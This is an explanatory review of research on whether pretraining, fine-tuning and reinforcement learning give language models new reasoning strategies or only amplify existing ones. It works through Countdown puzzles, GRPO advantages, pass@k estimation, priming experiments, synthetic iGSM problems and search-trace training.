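# Whether training data determines which problem-solving strategies a language model can use

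## What a strategy is, and the ways training could supply one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works on a problem in mathematics or programming, it usually writes out some reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning often follows methods that people also use. It may try an approach and drop it when it fails, work backwards from the goal, or solve an easier version of the problem first. The model learns these methods in training, without anyone programming them in. Training has several stages, which differ in the text they use and in how they treat wrong answers. Researchers disagree about whether the later stages can give a model new methods or only increase how often it uses methods it learned earlier.

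A strategy is a general approach, such as trial and error, that applies to many problems. Psychologists use the word in much the same way. *Age-Related Differences of Individuals' Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* quotes a definition of a strategy as a procedure, or set of procedures, "for achieving a higher level goal or task". It also describes a framework that separates which strategies a person has from how often they use each one, how well they carry it out and how they choose among them. These distinctions are also useful for language models, because we cannot tell from a rise in test scores which of the four has changed.

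### One puzzle, several ways in

Much of the research uses a number game called Countdown, in which the player gets a few numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) adopts a version in which a solution must use each number exactly once. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The sum 25 + 3 + 4 also equals 32, but it does not count because it leaves the 30 unused.

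A player who uses trial and error picks two numbers, combines them and looks at what is left. Adding 30 and 25 gives 55, and subtracting 3 and 4 from that gives 48, which is wrong. The player starts again with 30 − 25 = 5. Multiplying 5 by 3 gives 15, which leads to 19 or 60 but not to the target, while 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target. The search can be long, since each step allows as many moves as there are pairs of numbers times the four operations. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) use this formula to count 24 moves at the start, 12 when three numbers remain and 4 at the end, or 1,152 sequences in all.

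Working backwards starts from 32. It equals 8 × 4, and 4 is one of the numbers, so what remains is to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. This method can reach a dead end too. For example, 32 is also 30 + 2, but no combination of 25, 3 and 4 gives 2.

A player can also start with a smaller puzzle. The two large numbers, 30 and 25, are awkward, so the player replaces them with their difference and tries to make 32 from 5, 3 and 4. That puzzle has only 48 sequences of moves, and (5 + 3) × 4 solves it. Replacing the 5 with 30 − 25 then solves the original.

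All of these routes end in the same expression, so a checker that reads only the final answer cannot tell them apart. The strategies still apply to the next puzzle (24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, say), but the expression does not. The routes differ in the trace, the written reasoning between the question and the answer. To find strategies in traces, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues used another language model to look for four patterns: backtracking, verification (checking intermediate results), subgoal setting and backward chaining (working backwards). These labels depend on what the model writes down. Late in training, one of their models stopped remarking that a result was too high and just tried combinations until one worked. It was presumably still checking its results but no longer writing the checks down.

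### Where a strategy could come from

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. It can pick up strategies from text that shows them in use, but as Gandhi, Lee and colleagues point out, most text records the outcome of a decision and leaves out the process. A textbook would print (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 and omit the attempt that ended at 48. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. The full collections can still contain a great many examples.

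Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on demonstrations, which are traces that a person, a program or another model has produced. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, write out the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a question x and a demonstration with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

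L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

averaged over all the demonstrations. Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the demonstration, given the question and the tokens before it. Lowering L makes the model more likely to reproduce the demonstration token by token. If the demonstration contains a dead end and a recovery, the model learns to write both, with equal weight on each token. If it contains only the clean solution, it carries no information about failure. Either way the mistakes belong to the demonstrator. A model with a habit of leaving a number unused gets no direct correction for it. The same loss serves in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers add data of a chosen kind.

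In rejection fine-tuning, the model generates its own training examples. It samples several traces for each question, a checker compares each final answer with the known one, and the developers run SFT on only the traces that end correctly. The best-known version is STaR. If a trace contains a mistake but still ends correctly, it stays in the training data, and the model learns to copy the mistake too.

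Reinforcement learning (RL) also samples traces and checks the answers, but the failures take part in the update. A common method is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of G traces, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. Each trace then gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update raises the probability of every token in a trace if the trace's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* compares the fine-tuning methods by the weight each gives a trace, which is always 1 in SFT, 1 or 0 in rejection fine-tuning, and a positive or negative number in GRPO.

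Suppose that a model samples four traces for the puzzle above, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Sampled trace | Result | Weight in rejection fine-tuning | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32 | correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| 30 − 25 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15, 15 + 4 = 19 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| 30 + 25 = 55, 55 − 3 = 52, 52 − 4 = 48 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
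| 25 + 3 = 28, 28 + 4 = 32 | wrong, 30 unused | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO has no information about where a failed trace went wrong. The sensible opening 30 − 25 in the second row gets the same penalty as the useless steps after it. (A variant in *DeepSeekMath* scores each step separately, which needs a second model to do the scoring.) What rescues the method is comparison within the group. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards the net push on any feature of a trace has the sign of

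(share of successful traces with the feature) − (share of failed traces with the feature).

The opening 30 − 25 occurs in the one success and in a third of the failures, so it becomes more likely on balance. Leaving out a number occurs only in the failures, so it becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning lacks the second term, so it lowers the probability of the failures only indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to one. Abdulsalam and colleagues also derive that the two methods change the model in the same direction when samples are unlimited and updates are very small, so this contrast depends on having few samples.

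When every trace in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Rejection fine-tuning can't learn either, because there are no successful traces to keep. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task where the base model (the model before this training) never sampled a correct answer. None of the four received any reward or solved any test problem, even though two ran about five times as long as the others. All four learned the task when the base model started with a success rate of about 20%. These methods therefore depend heavily on the base model producing a useful trace at least occasionally.

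### Counting successes

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem, sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is the average over problems of

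1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With one correct answer in 200 and k = 100, exactly half of the sets contain it, so the estimate is 0.5. A tempting shortcut is to take 1/200 as the success rate p and compute 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That gives 0.39, and Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.

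Pass@k depends heavily on k, the number of samples allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On one of the problems, a single sample had a 0.005 chance of passing the tests, so one attempt would almost always fail, but 100 attempts had about a 39% chance of including a success. Researchers disagree about how to interpret pass@k before and after reinforcement learning (RL). By definition, it counts correct answers regardless of the strategy that produced them, which limits what it can show about strategies.

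### Rare and absent

Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle by working backwards in 1 of every 5,000 samples, and never solves it any other way. The chance of at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ, which is about 0.3% for 16 samples and about 18.5% for 1,024. An experimenter who draws 1,024 samples will therefore probably miss the solution, and would need about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

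Zero successes in 1,024 samples suggests that the true success rate is below about 1 in 340, because at any higher rate a run of failures that long would happen less than 5% of the time. Lower rates remain possible, including the 1 in 5,000 of the example. Pooling results from many problems gives a tighter bound, but only on the average rate. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model on puzzles in which it rewrites strings of symbols. In their two hardest groups, which contained 32 problems, the model had no successes in 1,024 samples on each. By the same arithmetic, its average success rate on those problems was below roughly 1 in 11,000, though the rate on a single problem could be higher. After RL, the model solved problems from those groups within 16 samples.

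The true rate is hardly ever exactly zero in a formal sense. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every possible token a probability above zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*, every finite trace that the rules of generation permit therefore also has a probability above zero. By this standard a model "has" every strategy anyone could write down, along with every sequence of nonsense, so the standard is too weak to be useful. Wu and colleagues instead ask whether the success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. Real zeros do arise from the way people run the model. Abdulsalam and colleagues allowed only the five likeliest tokens at each step during RL, which gives every other token a probability of zero. They also capped the output at 256 tokens, which was too short for the ordinary step-by-step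 solution to their harder problems.

Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce a rare strategy only if the model samples it during training. The RL run in *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 samples for each. A strategy that succeeded once in every 5,000 samples would succeed about 1,800 times in a single pass through the questions, and GRPO would reinforce it each time. A strategy with a rate of one in a trillion would almost certainly never appear, so for that run it would be effectively absent.

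People often confuse three claims about a model and a strategy. The weakest is that the model does not use the strategy by default. A few ordinary samples can establish this, but it can stop being true when the prompt changes. In Zhou and Li's work on Countdown, a model trained with RL could still carry out solutions that it had mostly stopped starting. It rarely began with certain opening moves, and it completed solutions by those routes only 1.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, the figure rose to 21.2%.

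A stronger claim is that nobody observed the strategy in a given number of samples. That result depends on the prompt, sampling method and length limit as well as the model, and it puts an upper bound on how often the model uses the strategy without showing that it never does. The strongest claim is that the model cannot use the strategy. No number of failures is enough to establish this without some further reason, such as a length limit that rules the strategy out, or at least evidence that the model still fails when someone supplies the first steps. Even then, the claim covers only the model as it stands, and more training might change the result.

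Whether training data determines a model's strategies depends on what each kind of training can change. If a model works backwards in 2% of its traces before RL and 50% afterwards, RL has made a known strategy more frequent, which is selection. If the earlier rate was too low to detect, RL may have amplified a very rare strategy, or it may have combined steps the model already had into a procedure it did not produce before, which is composition. Sampling the base model cannot distinguish these two cases. Knowing what was in the pretraining text helps, but researchers lack this information for most models. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem by generating all of the pretraining data for their small model.

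## Strategies a model already has from pretraining

Two base models of the same size can gain very different amounts from the same reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues began their 2025 work on Countdown with such a pair, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each has about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each solved few puzzles at the start.

The researchers trained both models for 250 steps with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They sampled four traces per puzzle and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. Around step 30, Qwen's traces became much longer and its accuracy started to rise. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

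To see what differed, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count their four behaviours in sampled traces. Noting that a sequence gives 1 when the target is 22 counted as verification, and saying that an approach won't work and then trying a new one counted as backtracking. Breaking the puzzle into intermediate targets counted as subgoal setting, and reasoning that a target of 75 calls for a number that divides it counted as backward chaining.

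As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama showed little of any of the four behaviours throughout. Even before RL began, the Qwen base model showed all four more often than the small Llama, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times as large. The larger Llama showed most of the behaviours more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

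This comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the gains. Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining text and in many other ways, and any of those differences could have produced both the behaviours and the better results.

### Adding the behaviours before RL

A stronger test is to take one model and change only the behaviours it starts with. Gandhi and colleagues did this by "priming", a short round of SFT before the RL. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles under instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid the others. They then trained the model being tested on 1,000 of these solutions for five epochs and kept the other 200 for evaluation.

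Five of the seven priming datasets contained backtracking. One had backtracking alone, three paired it with one each of verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining, and one had all four behaviours. The other two datasets were controls with no reasoning. One had empty reasoning, and the other had placeholder text as long as the traces in the all-behaviours set.

After priming with backtracking, Llama improved a great deal under RL and matched or exceeded unprimed Qwen. After priming with either control, it ended at about 30 to 35%, roughly where it had ended without priming. So neither longer output nor an extra round of fine-tuning was enough to produce the improvement. Priming with empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped showing the behaviours it had started with.

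The researchers also made a variant of the all-behaviours set that contained only wrong solutions. Llama did as well after priming on these as after priming on correct ones. Other work on wrong-answer traces conflicts with this result (see the section on fine-tuning on a model's own traces). Llama may still have learned how to write out a search from the wrong solutions. The RL that followed rewarded only correct answers, so it could correct the outcomes.

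RL kept only some of what priming had added. When the priming set contained all four behaviours, RL increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. When the set contained only backtracking and one of the latter two, that one lasted through training. Whether RL keeps a behaviour seems to depend on which others are available as well as on the task.

Because only the priming text differed, these experiments support the causal claim that showing Llama-3.2-3B traces with backtracking before RL makes RL on Countdown work much better. Gandhi and colleagues go further and describe the four behaviours as necessary for this kind of improvement. The design doesn't establish that for each behaviour, since every successful priming set contained backtracking and none tested verification or backward chaining by itself. Priming, RL and testing also all used Countdown,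 so Llama may have learned how to search in this game without learning to backtrack anywhere else.

### Supplying them from general text

Gandhi and colleagues recognised the last problem and tried to supply the behaviours through text unrelated to Countdown. They had surveyed 200,000 documents and found little backtracking or verification. The survey supports no causal claim by itself, but it suggested testing whether a model trained on text with more of these behaviours would gain more from RL.

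They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into a set that showed the behaviours and a control set that showed almost none. A larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then rewrote the documents in both sets as questions, thinking processes and answers. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with a full pretraining run. After continued pretraining on the first set, Llama performed about as well under RL as Qwen did. After continued pretraining on the control set, it improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama.

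The control matched the amount, source and format of the text, so this second intervention also supports a causal claim. It extends that claim to training text from outside Countdown, but the RL and the test still used Countdown.

The rewriting also complicates the result. The larger Qwen was instructed to make sure the behaviours appeared in the thinking process for the first set, but not for the control set. The enriched text was partly web authors' reasoning and partly what Qwen wrote on request, so Llama may have caught up with the small Qwen partly by imitating the larger one. The experiment shows that text seen before RL can supply the behaviours, but it is weaker evidence that selecting ordinary web pages, without rewriting them, would do the same.

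Other researchers have found similar behaviours, at low rates, in models before RL. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers to MATH500, a set of competition problems. RL can still reinforce a behaviour this rare, because with 64 samples per question it would appear at least once on about a third of the questions.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models during pretraining, including OLMo-2, whose training data is public. The researchers gave each model reasoning that led to a wrong answer and checked whether the model could still solve the task. They observed reflection consistently during pretraining and present this as evidence against DeepSeek's report that reflection emerges through RL. The two findings are compatible if RL makes an existing behaviour much more common.

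The change can be modest, as a more recent count shows. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) classified each step of one model's reasoning on a 2025 mathematics competition, before and after RL. Verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of steps, backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%, and subgoal setting from 0.5% to 1.4%. The model clearly used these three before RL. Backward chaining rose from a share that rounds to zero to 1.0%, so the model may have used it very rarely before RL or not at all.

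### Pretraining on a known mixture

Alibaba has not disclosed all of Qwen's pretraining data, so outsiders can't trace its behaviours back to particular documents. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this difficulty by pretraining their own models from scratch on open datasets. The models were small, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Most of the mixtures combined general mathematical text and code with up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format:

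| Dataset | Problems | Format of the solutions | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | a Python function with a fixed name | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | ordinary prose | Llama-3.1-405B |

A simple text search could then identify which format an output followed. Zhao and colleagues ran RL on the training questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and tracked the share of each format during training.

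In less than one pass through the questions, the 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets switched to writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style functions. The switch coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly, so some of the lost variety had been useful. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model preserved some prose answers, with about the same accuracy on single answers, and pass@64 stayed steady.

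It is harder to predict which format will dominate after RL. One small model was pretrained on one pass of TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but RL shifted its answers to the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight passes. The shares before RL were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but this time RL shifted the answers to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. The model ended less accurate than in the first run, and its accuracy declined near the end of training.

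Model size also affected the outcome. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on all three sets, converged on prose, even though prose had been its rarest format and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to answer correctly in prose.

Abdulsalam and colleagues derived a rule that a single update makes a feature of a trace more likely when that feature is more common among successes than among failures. On a typical question, this should favour the more accurate format at first. But accuracy within each format changes during training, so the rule can't predict which format a long run will end with. Zhao and colleagues found that the most accurate format usually became dominant, but these cases were exceptions.

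Small models also reached higher accuracy after RL when TinyGSM was repeated more often in the pretraining mixture, up to eight times, and the model with the most repetitions gained the most from RL. That model scored below 45% on GSM8K after three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, compared with 60% after PPO. Rejection fine-tuning generally shifted the formats only mildly. Zhao and colleagues think the change may have been slower because each round restarted from the original base model.

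This is good evidence of selection, but mostly among formats rather than strategies. In one TinyGSM problem, a buyer has $18, is $9 short and is paying $0.75 per orange. A Python function and a paragraph of prose would both use the same strategy, adding 18 and 9 and dividing by 0.75. The search for formats would also have missed a new method, because it counted any output without the code markers as prose. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds a comparable amplification of reasoning patterns and attributes it to RL selecting the patterns that suit the mix of problems.

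RL improved more than the format of the models' answers. After RL on GSM8K alone, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 rose from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, a harder set. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.5 classify the errors that RL corrected, and it labeled most as misreadings of the question or flawed logic and fewer as arithmetic mistakes. The models that improved most had been pretrained on synthetic problems resembling those in MATH. A model whose only worked problems in pretraining came from TinyGSM improved from 4.8% to 9.6%. Single-answer accuracy on recent problems from AIME, a more difficult competition, barely changed for any of the models.

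*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to many more models, using chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces and then ran RL on chess puzzles. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL, and models with more pretraining improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematical text.

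The chess results also suggest that RL can do more than amplify what a model already tends to do. On easy puzzles, RL mainly reinforced correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it could also bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, although it reinforced some wrong moves too. A single move is much less than a strategy, so this doesn't show that RL produced a new way of playing.

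Reasoning examples in pretraining may also be hard to replace later. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compared models pretrained with and without such examples, and found that the models without them did not catch up even when their SFT data was doubled. The comparison measured accuracy, so the advantage could come from better knowledge, fewer mistakes, or additional strategies.

Training examples of a strategy don't have to cover every case in which a model can use it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained one-layer networks on individual facts, on chains that joined several facts, or on a mixture of both. The chains used only some of the facts. On test chains that involved the other facts, the networks trained on the mixture did best. They had learned from the training chains how to join facts, and could apply this to facts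 they had seen only individually.

### Planning that no example spelled out

Some researchers go further and claim that a model can learn a strategy its training text never shows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems called iGSM. A program generates each problem and its solution, so the researchers knew everything the models had seen. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts), which keeps the numbers small.

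Some of the information in these problems is irrelevant. Ye and colleagues give a simple example where X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X = 5 and then Y = 7, and leaves out E. A solver can also get the right answer without planning, by computing every quantity in turn. To leave out E, the solver has to work out in advance that Y doesn't depend on it, for instance by reasoning backwards from the question.

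The trained model solved about 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on and almost never computed an unnecessary quantity. It also solved many problems that required more operations than any in its training data. The training solutions all contained only the necessary steps, but none included the reasoning that identifies those steps. Ye and colleagues concluded that the model plans before it writes, and that a model can learn this backward thinking "without needing to be directly included in the training data", at least for grade-school mathematics with abundant data.

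In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the brevity came from planning or from the training solutions. They followed the same recipe with a 124-million-parameter model but changed the training traces. In one version, every trace computed all the quantities in the problem, needed or not. In another, 90% of the traces did this and 10% were minimal. The results below are for problems with 15 operations, the longest in the training range.

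| Training traces | Minimal traces in the output | Minimal, where there was something to omit | Unneeded quantities per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minimal | 99.9% | nearly all | 0.00 |
| 10% minimal | 73.9% | about 58% | 1.20 |
| All with every quantity computed | 40.2% | about 4% | 2.45 |

The third column follows from another number in the paper: 37.8% of the test problems had nothing unnecessary to compute, so any normal solution to them would be minimal. Without those problems, the 40.2% falls to almost zero. The model trained on full traces computed an average of 2.45 of the 2.66 unneeded quantities per problem. It did not develop the shorter solutions by itself, which is unsurprising because its training penalised them.

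The middle row is harder to interpret. Only a tenth of the training traces were deliberately minimal, yet the model left out everything unnecessary in more than half of the problems where it could, so it evidently wasn't reproducing the two styles in their original proportions. However, Puduppully and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which can turn a slight tendency into a consistent one. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model favours short solutions in general, but it does suggest that a small share of examples can be enough to teach the behaviour.

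Every training problem asked about the final quantity in the network of dependencies, the one that nothing else depends on. A model could therefore produce minimal solutions by always computing towards that quantity, without using the question to decide what to include. In a second test, Puduppully and colleagues kept the original training on minimal solutions and the same problem text, but asked about a different quantity. Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Of the unnecessary quantities computed, 89 to 97% lay on the route to the original final quantity, though such quantities made up only 18 to 28% of those available.

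Puduppully and colleagues interpret this as a failure of minimality, and the errors do show that the model partly follows a habit from training. But more than 90% of the correct solutions to the changed questions were still minimal, and a model that ignored the question would have done far worse. The model may have produced some of these minimal solutions just by stopping once it reached the requested quantity, which takes less planning than choosing the right steps from the start.

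On problems with 15 operations, the retest's version of the original model did about as well as the one Ye and colleagues had trained, but it did considerably worse on longer problems. At 23 operations, it gave a correct answer with a valid trace 39.7% of the time, compared with the 76.8% they had reported. The comparison in the table is safer because it uses problem lengths at which the two models performed similarly.

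Puduppully and colleagues also found evidence that a written trace may not reflect the strategy a model used. They trained a model on traces taken from other, unrelated problems. It still answered 82% of the problems in its training range correctly, although every trace it wrote was unrelated to the problem it was answering. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on problems with up to four operations but only about 20% at fifteen, so the model could compute the answers to short problems without writing out the steps. Counts of behaviours in written traces, such as those for Countdown, are open to the same doubt. The priming result is less open to this doubt because primed Llama and its controls differed in how many answers they got right.

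Ye and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal state. The retest did not repeat this part of the work. Before the model had written any of its solution, a probe could identify which quantities the answer depended on, with an accuracy of about 95% or more on the standard problems. Before the question had appeared, another probe could identify which quantities depended on which others with about 99% accuracy, compared with 83% for always guessing that there was no dependency. The same probes did much worse on a network with random weights, so the information came mostly from the model's training.

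A probe can find information that the model never uses, but there is some evidence of use here, because errors in the internal state tended to match errors in the written solution. When the model computed an unnecessary quantity after a change of question, the probe had marked that quantity as necessary in half to two-thirds of cases on the easier problem set and in about four-fifths on the harder one.

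The retest rules out minimal solutions as evidence that the model learned to be selective without examples of selectivity, because every original training trace showed which steps to include and the SFT-style loss penalised any other step. The model may still have learned without instruction how to choose those steps. Working out which quantities the answer depends on helps to predict a minimal solution, and the probes suggest that the model learned to do this internally, although no trace explained how. Its knowledge of dependencies that no answer required is a better candidate for an untaught skill. However, that knowledge could be a by-product of preparing for the question, since a model that reads the problem first can work out in advance how the quantities are related.

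## Learning trial and error from demonstrations

The iGSM solutions that taught a small model to leave out unnecessary steps were correct at every step. Solutions like these can teach a model which step to take next, but they give it no practice at noticing that a step has failed and trying another. Several groups have tested whether demonstrations that include failures can provide that practice.

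### What a clean solution leaves out

In a clean demonstration, every token follows correct text, so SFT on these demonstrations never shows the model what should come after a wrong step. When the model later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that wasn't in the demonstrations.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compare this with a self-driving system that learned only from correct driving. On the road, the car drifted until it straddled the edge of the lane, because the system's training data had almost no examples of returning to the middle. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

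Written mathematics has the same gap. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell et al., 2025) gives the example of a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The task is to show that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, and those who succeeded experimented a lot with the geometry first.

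The solution is easy to find online, but there is little or no discussion of why the standard tools fail. Its opening step also makes sense only to someone who already knows how the argument ends. Xiang and colleagues describe how such a text comes about as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a),

where q is the question, the z's are the thoughts and attempts that the author had along the way, and the s's and a are the published steps and answer. A model trained on the published text sees q, the s's and a, but none of the z's.

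Fine-tuning data made for chatbots has very few signs of recovery either. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hmm". In five widely used fine-tuning datasets, the median example had none and 95% of examples had at most one. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The count is rough because "but" has many other uses, but the difference is large.

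### Writing a search as text

To demonstrate trial and error, someone has to write the failed attempts into the trace. This is what a simplified trace could look like for the puzzle of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

| Line of the trace | What it records |
|---|---|
| Target 32, numbers 25, 30, 3, 4 | state |
| Try 30 + 25 = 55, leaving 55, 3, 4 | attempt |
| Try 55 − 3 = 52, leaving 52, 4 | attempt |
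| Try 52 − 4 = 48, which is not 32 | dead end |
| Go back to 25, 30, 3, 4 | return |
| Try 30 − 25 = 5, leaving 5, 3, 4 | attempt |
| Try 5 + 3 = 8, leaving 8, 4 | attempt |
| Try 8 × 4 = 32, target reached | success |

A language model can only add text, so it can't erase the 55. It goes back by writing out the earlier state again and continuing from there. (A systematic search would try the other ways of combining 52 and 4 before returning to the start.)

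In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues generated traces like this with 12 simple search programs. Two were depth-first and followed one line of moves to its end before going back. The other ten were breadth-first. They listed the possible moves at each stage, kept the best one to five, and developed those side by side.

Each program scored positions with one of two rules of thumb. The first is the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. After 30 − 25 = 5, the remaining numbers 5, 3 and 4 add up to 12, which is 20 away from the target of 32. The second is the distance from that sum to the nearest factor of the target, which here is 4 because the nearest factors of 32 are 8 and 16. The traces include the states, moves and returns but not these scores, so a model trained on them has to infer which moves a program would rank higher.

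### Half-failed searches as training data

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 of these traces, only about 57% of which reached the target. They trained a second model of the same size for the same number of steps on the shortest clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles, so it saw far more correct answers. On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on search traces solved 51.27% and the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%. The pattern was similar for targets that neither model had seen in training.

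This is good evidence that a model can learn to carry out a search in its own text. The model did so without a program to keep track of the remaining numbers, and it made only about two arithmetic errors per trace. The evidence that search traces are better training data than clean solutions is weaker, because the model trained on search traces had more chances to find the solution than the other model, which wrote one short solution. A search trace could run to about 4,000 tokens, enough to test dozens of combinations, and it counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in it.

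To test whether the model was imitating one of the 12 programs, the researchers counted the states its search shared with each program's search on the same puzzle, then divided by the number of states in the longer search. The scores ranged from 0.27, for a breadth-first program, to 0.57, for depth-first search with the first rule of thumb. So the model did not simply adopt one program, but it may not have invented a strategy either, because imitating a different program on each puzzle would also produce a moderate overlap with all of them.

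The researchers then trained the model further on its own output, using two methods separately. STaR trained it on 100,000 correct traces per round for three rounds, and APA, an RL method, rewarded correct and short traces. On new puzzles, STaR improved the model's score by about 5 percentage points and APA by about 6. Both models also moved towards states that the second rule of thumb favours, and the APA model's searches overlapped less with those of the 12 programs.

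In the best-known result of this further training, the models solved about 36% of 10,000 "previously unsolved" problems. These were training puzzles that the search program had failed to solve when the researchers made the dataset, though another of the 12 programs might well have solved them. The models solved only about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve.

Solving even those 4% doesn't require a new strategy. The programs fail mainly because they discard positions that look unpromising, so a model that sometimes ignores their rules of thumb will occasionally find solutions they missed. Gandhi and colleagues write only that the models potentially discovered new methods.

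### Failed proofs

*Learn from Failure* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested demonstrations of failure on a pretrained language model, Llama-2-7B. The model had to prove theorems of intuitionistic propositional logic, which has stricter rules of proof than ordinary logic. The proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

Proving that p implies "p or q" can involve trial and error. A prover assumes p and chooses which half of "p or q" to prove. If it chooses q, it gets stuck because nothing is known about q. It then goes back, chooses p and finishes at once. An and colleagues used a search algorithm to produce proofs with such detours for about 110,000 theorems, and trained a model called TrialMaster on these proofs. At test time, TrialMaster wrote one step at a time, Lean computed the resulting state, and the model received the whole history, including failed branches.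 It could also write an instruction to return to an earlier state.

The test that separated the models used 1,000 theorems with longer proofs than any in training.

| Training proofs | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Correct steps only | 59.3% |
| With failed attempts, of any length | 72.4% |
| With failed attempts, short ones preferred, failed steps left out of the loss | 75.6% |
| With failed attempts, short ones preferred, all steps in the loss | 88.7% |

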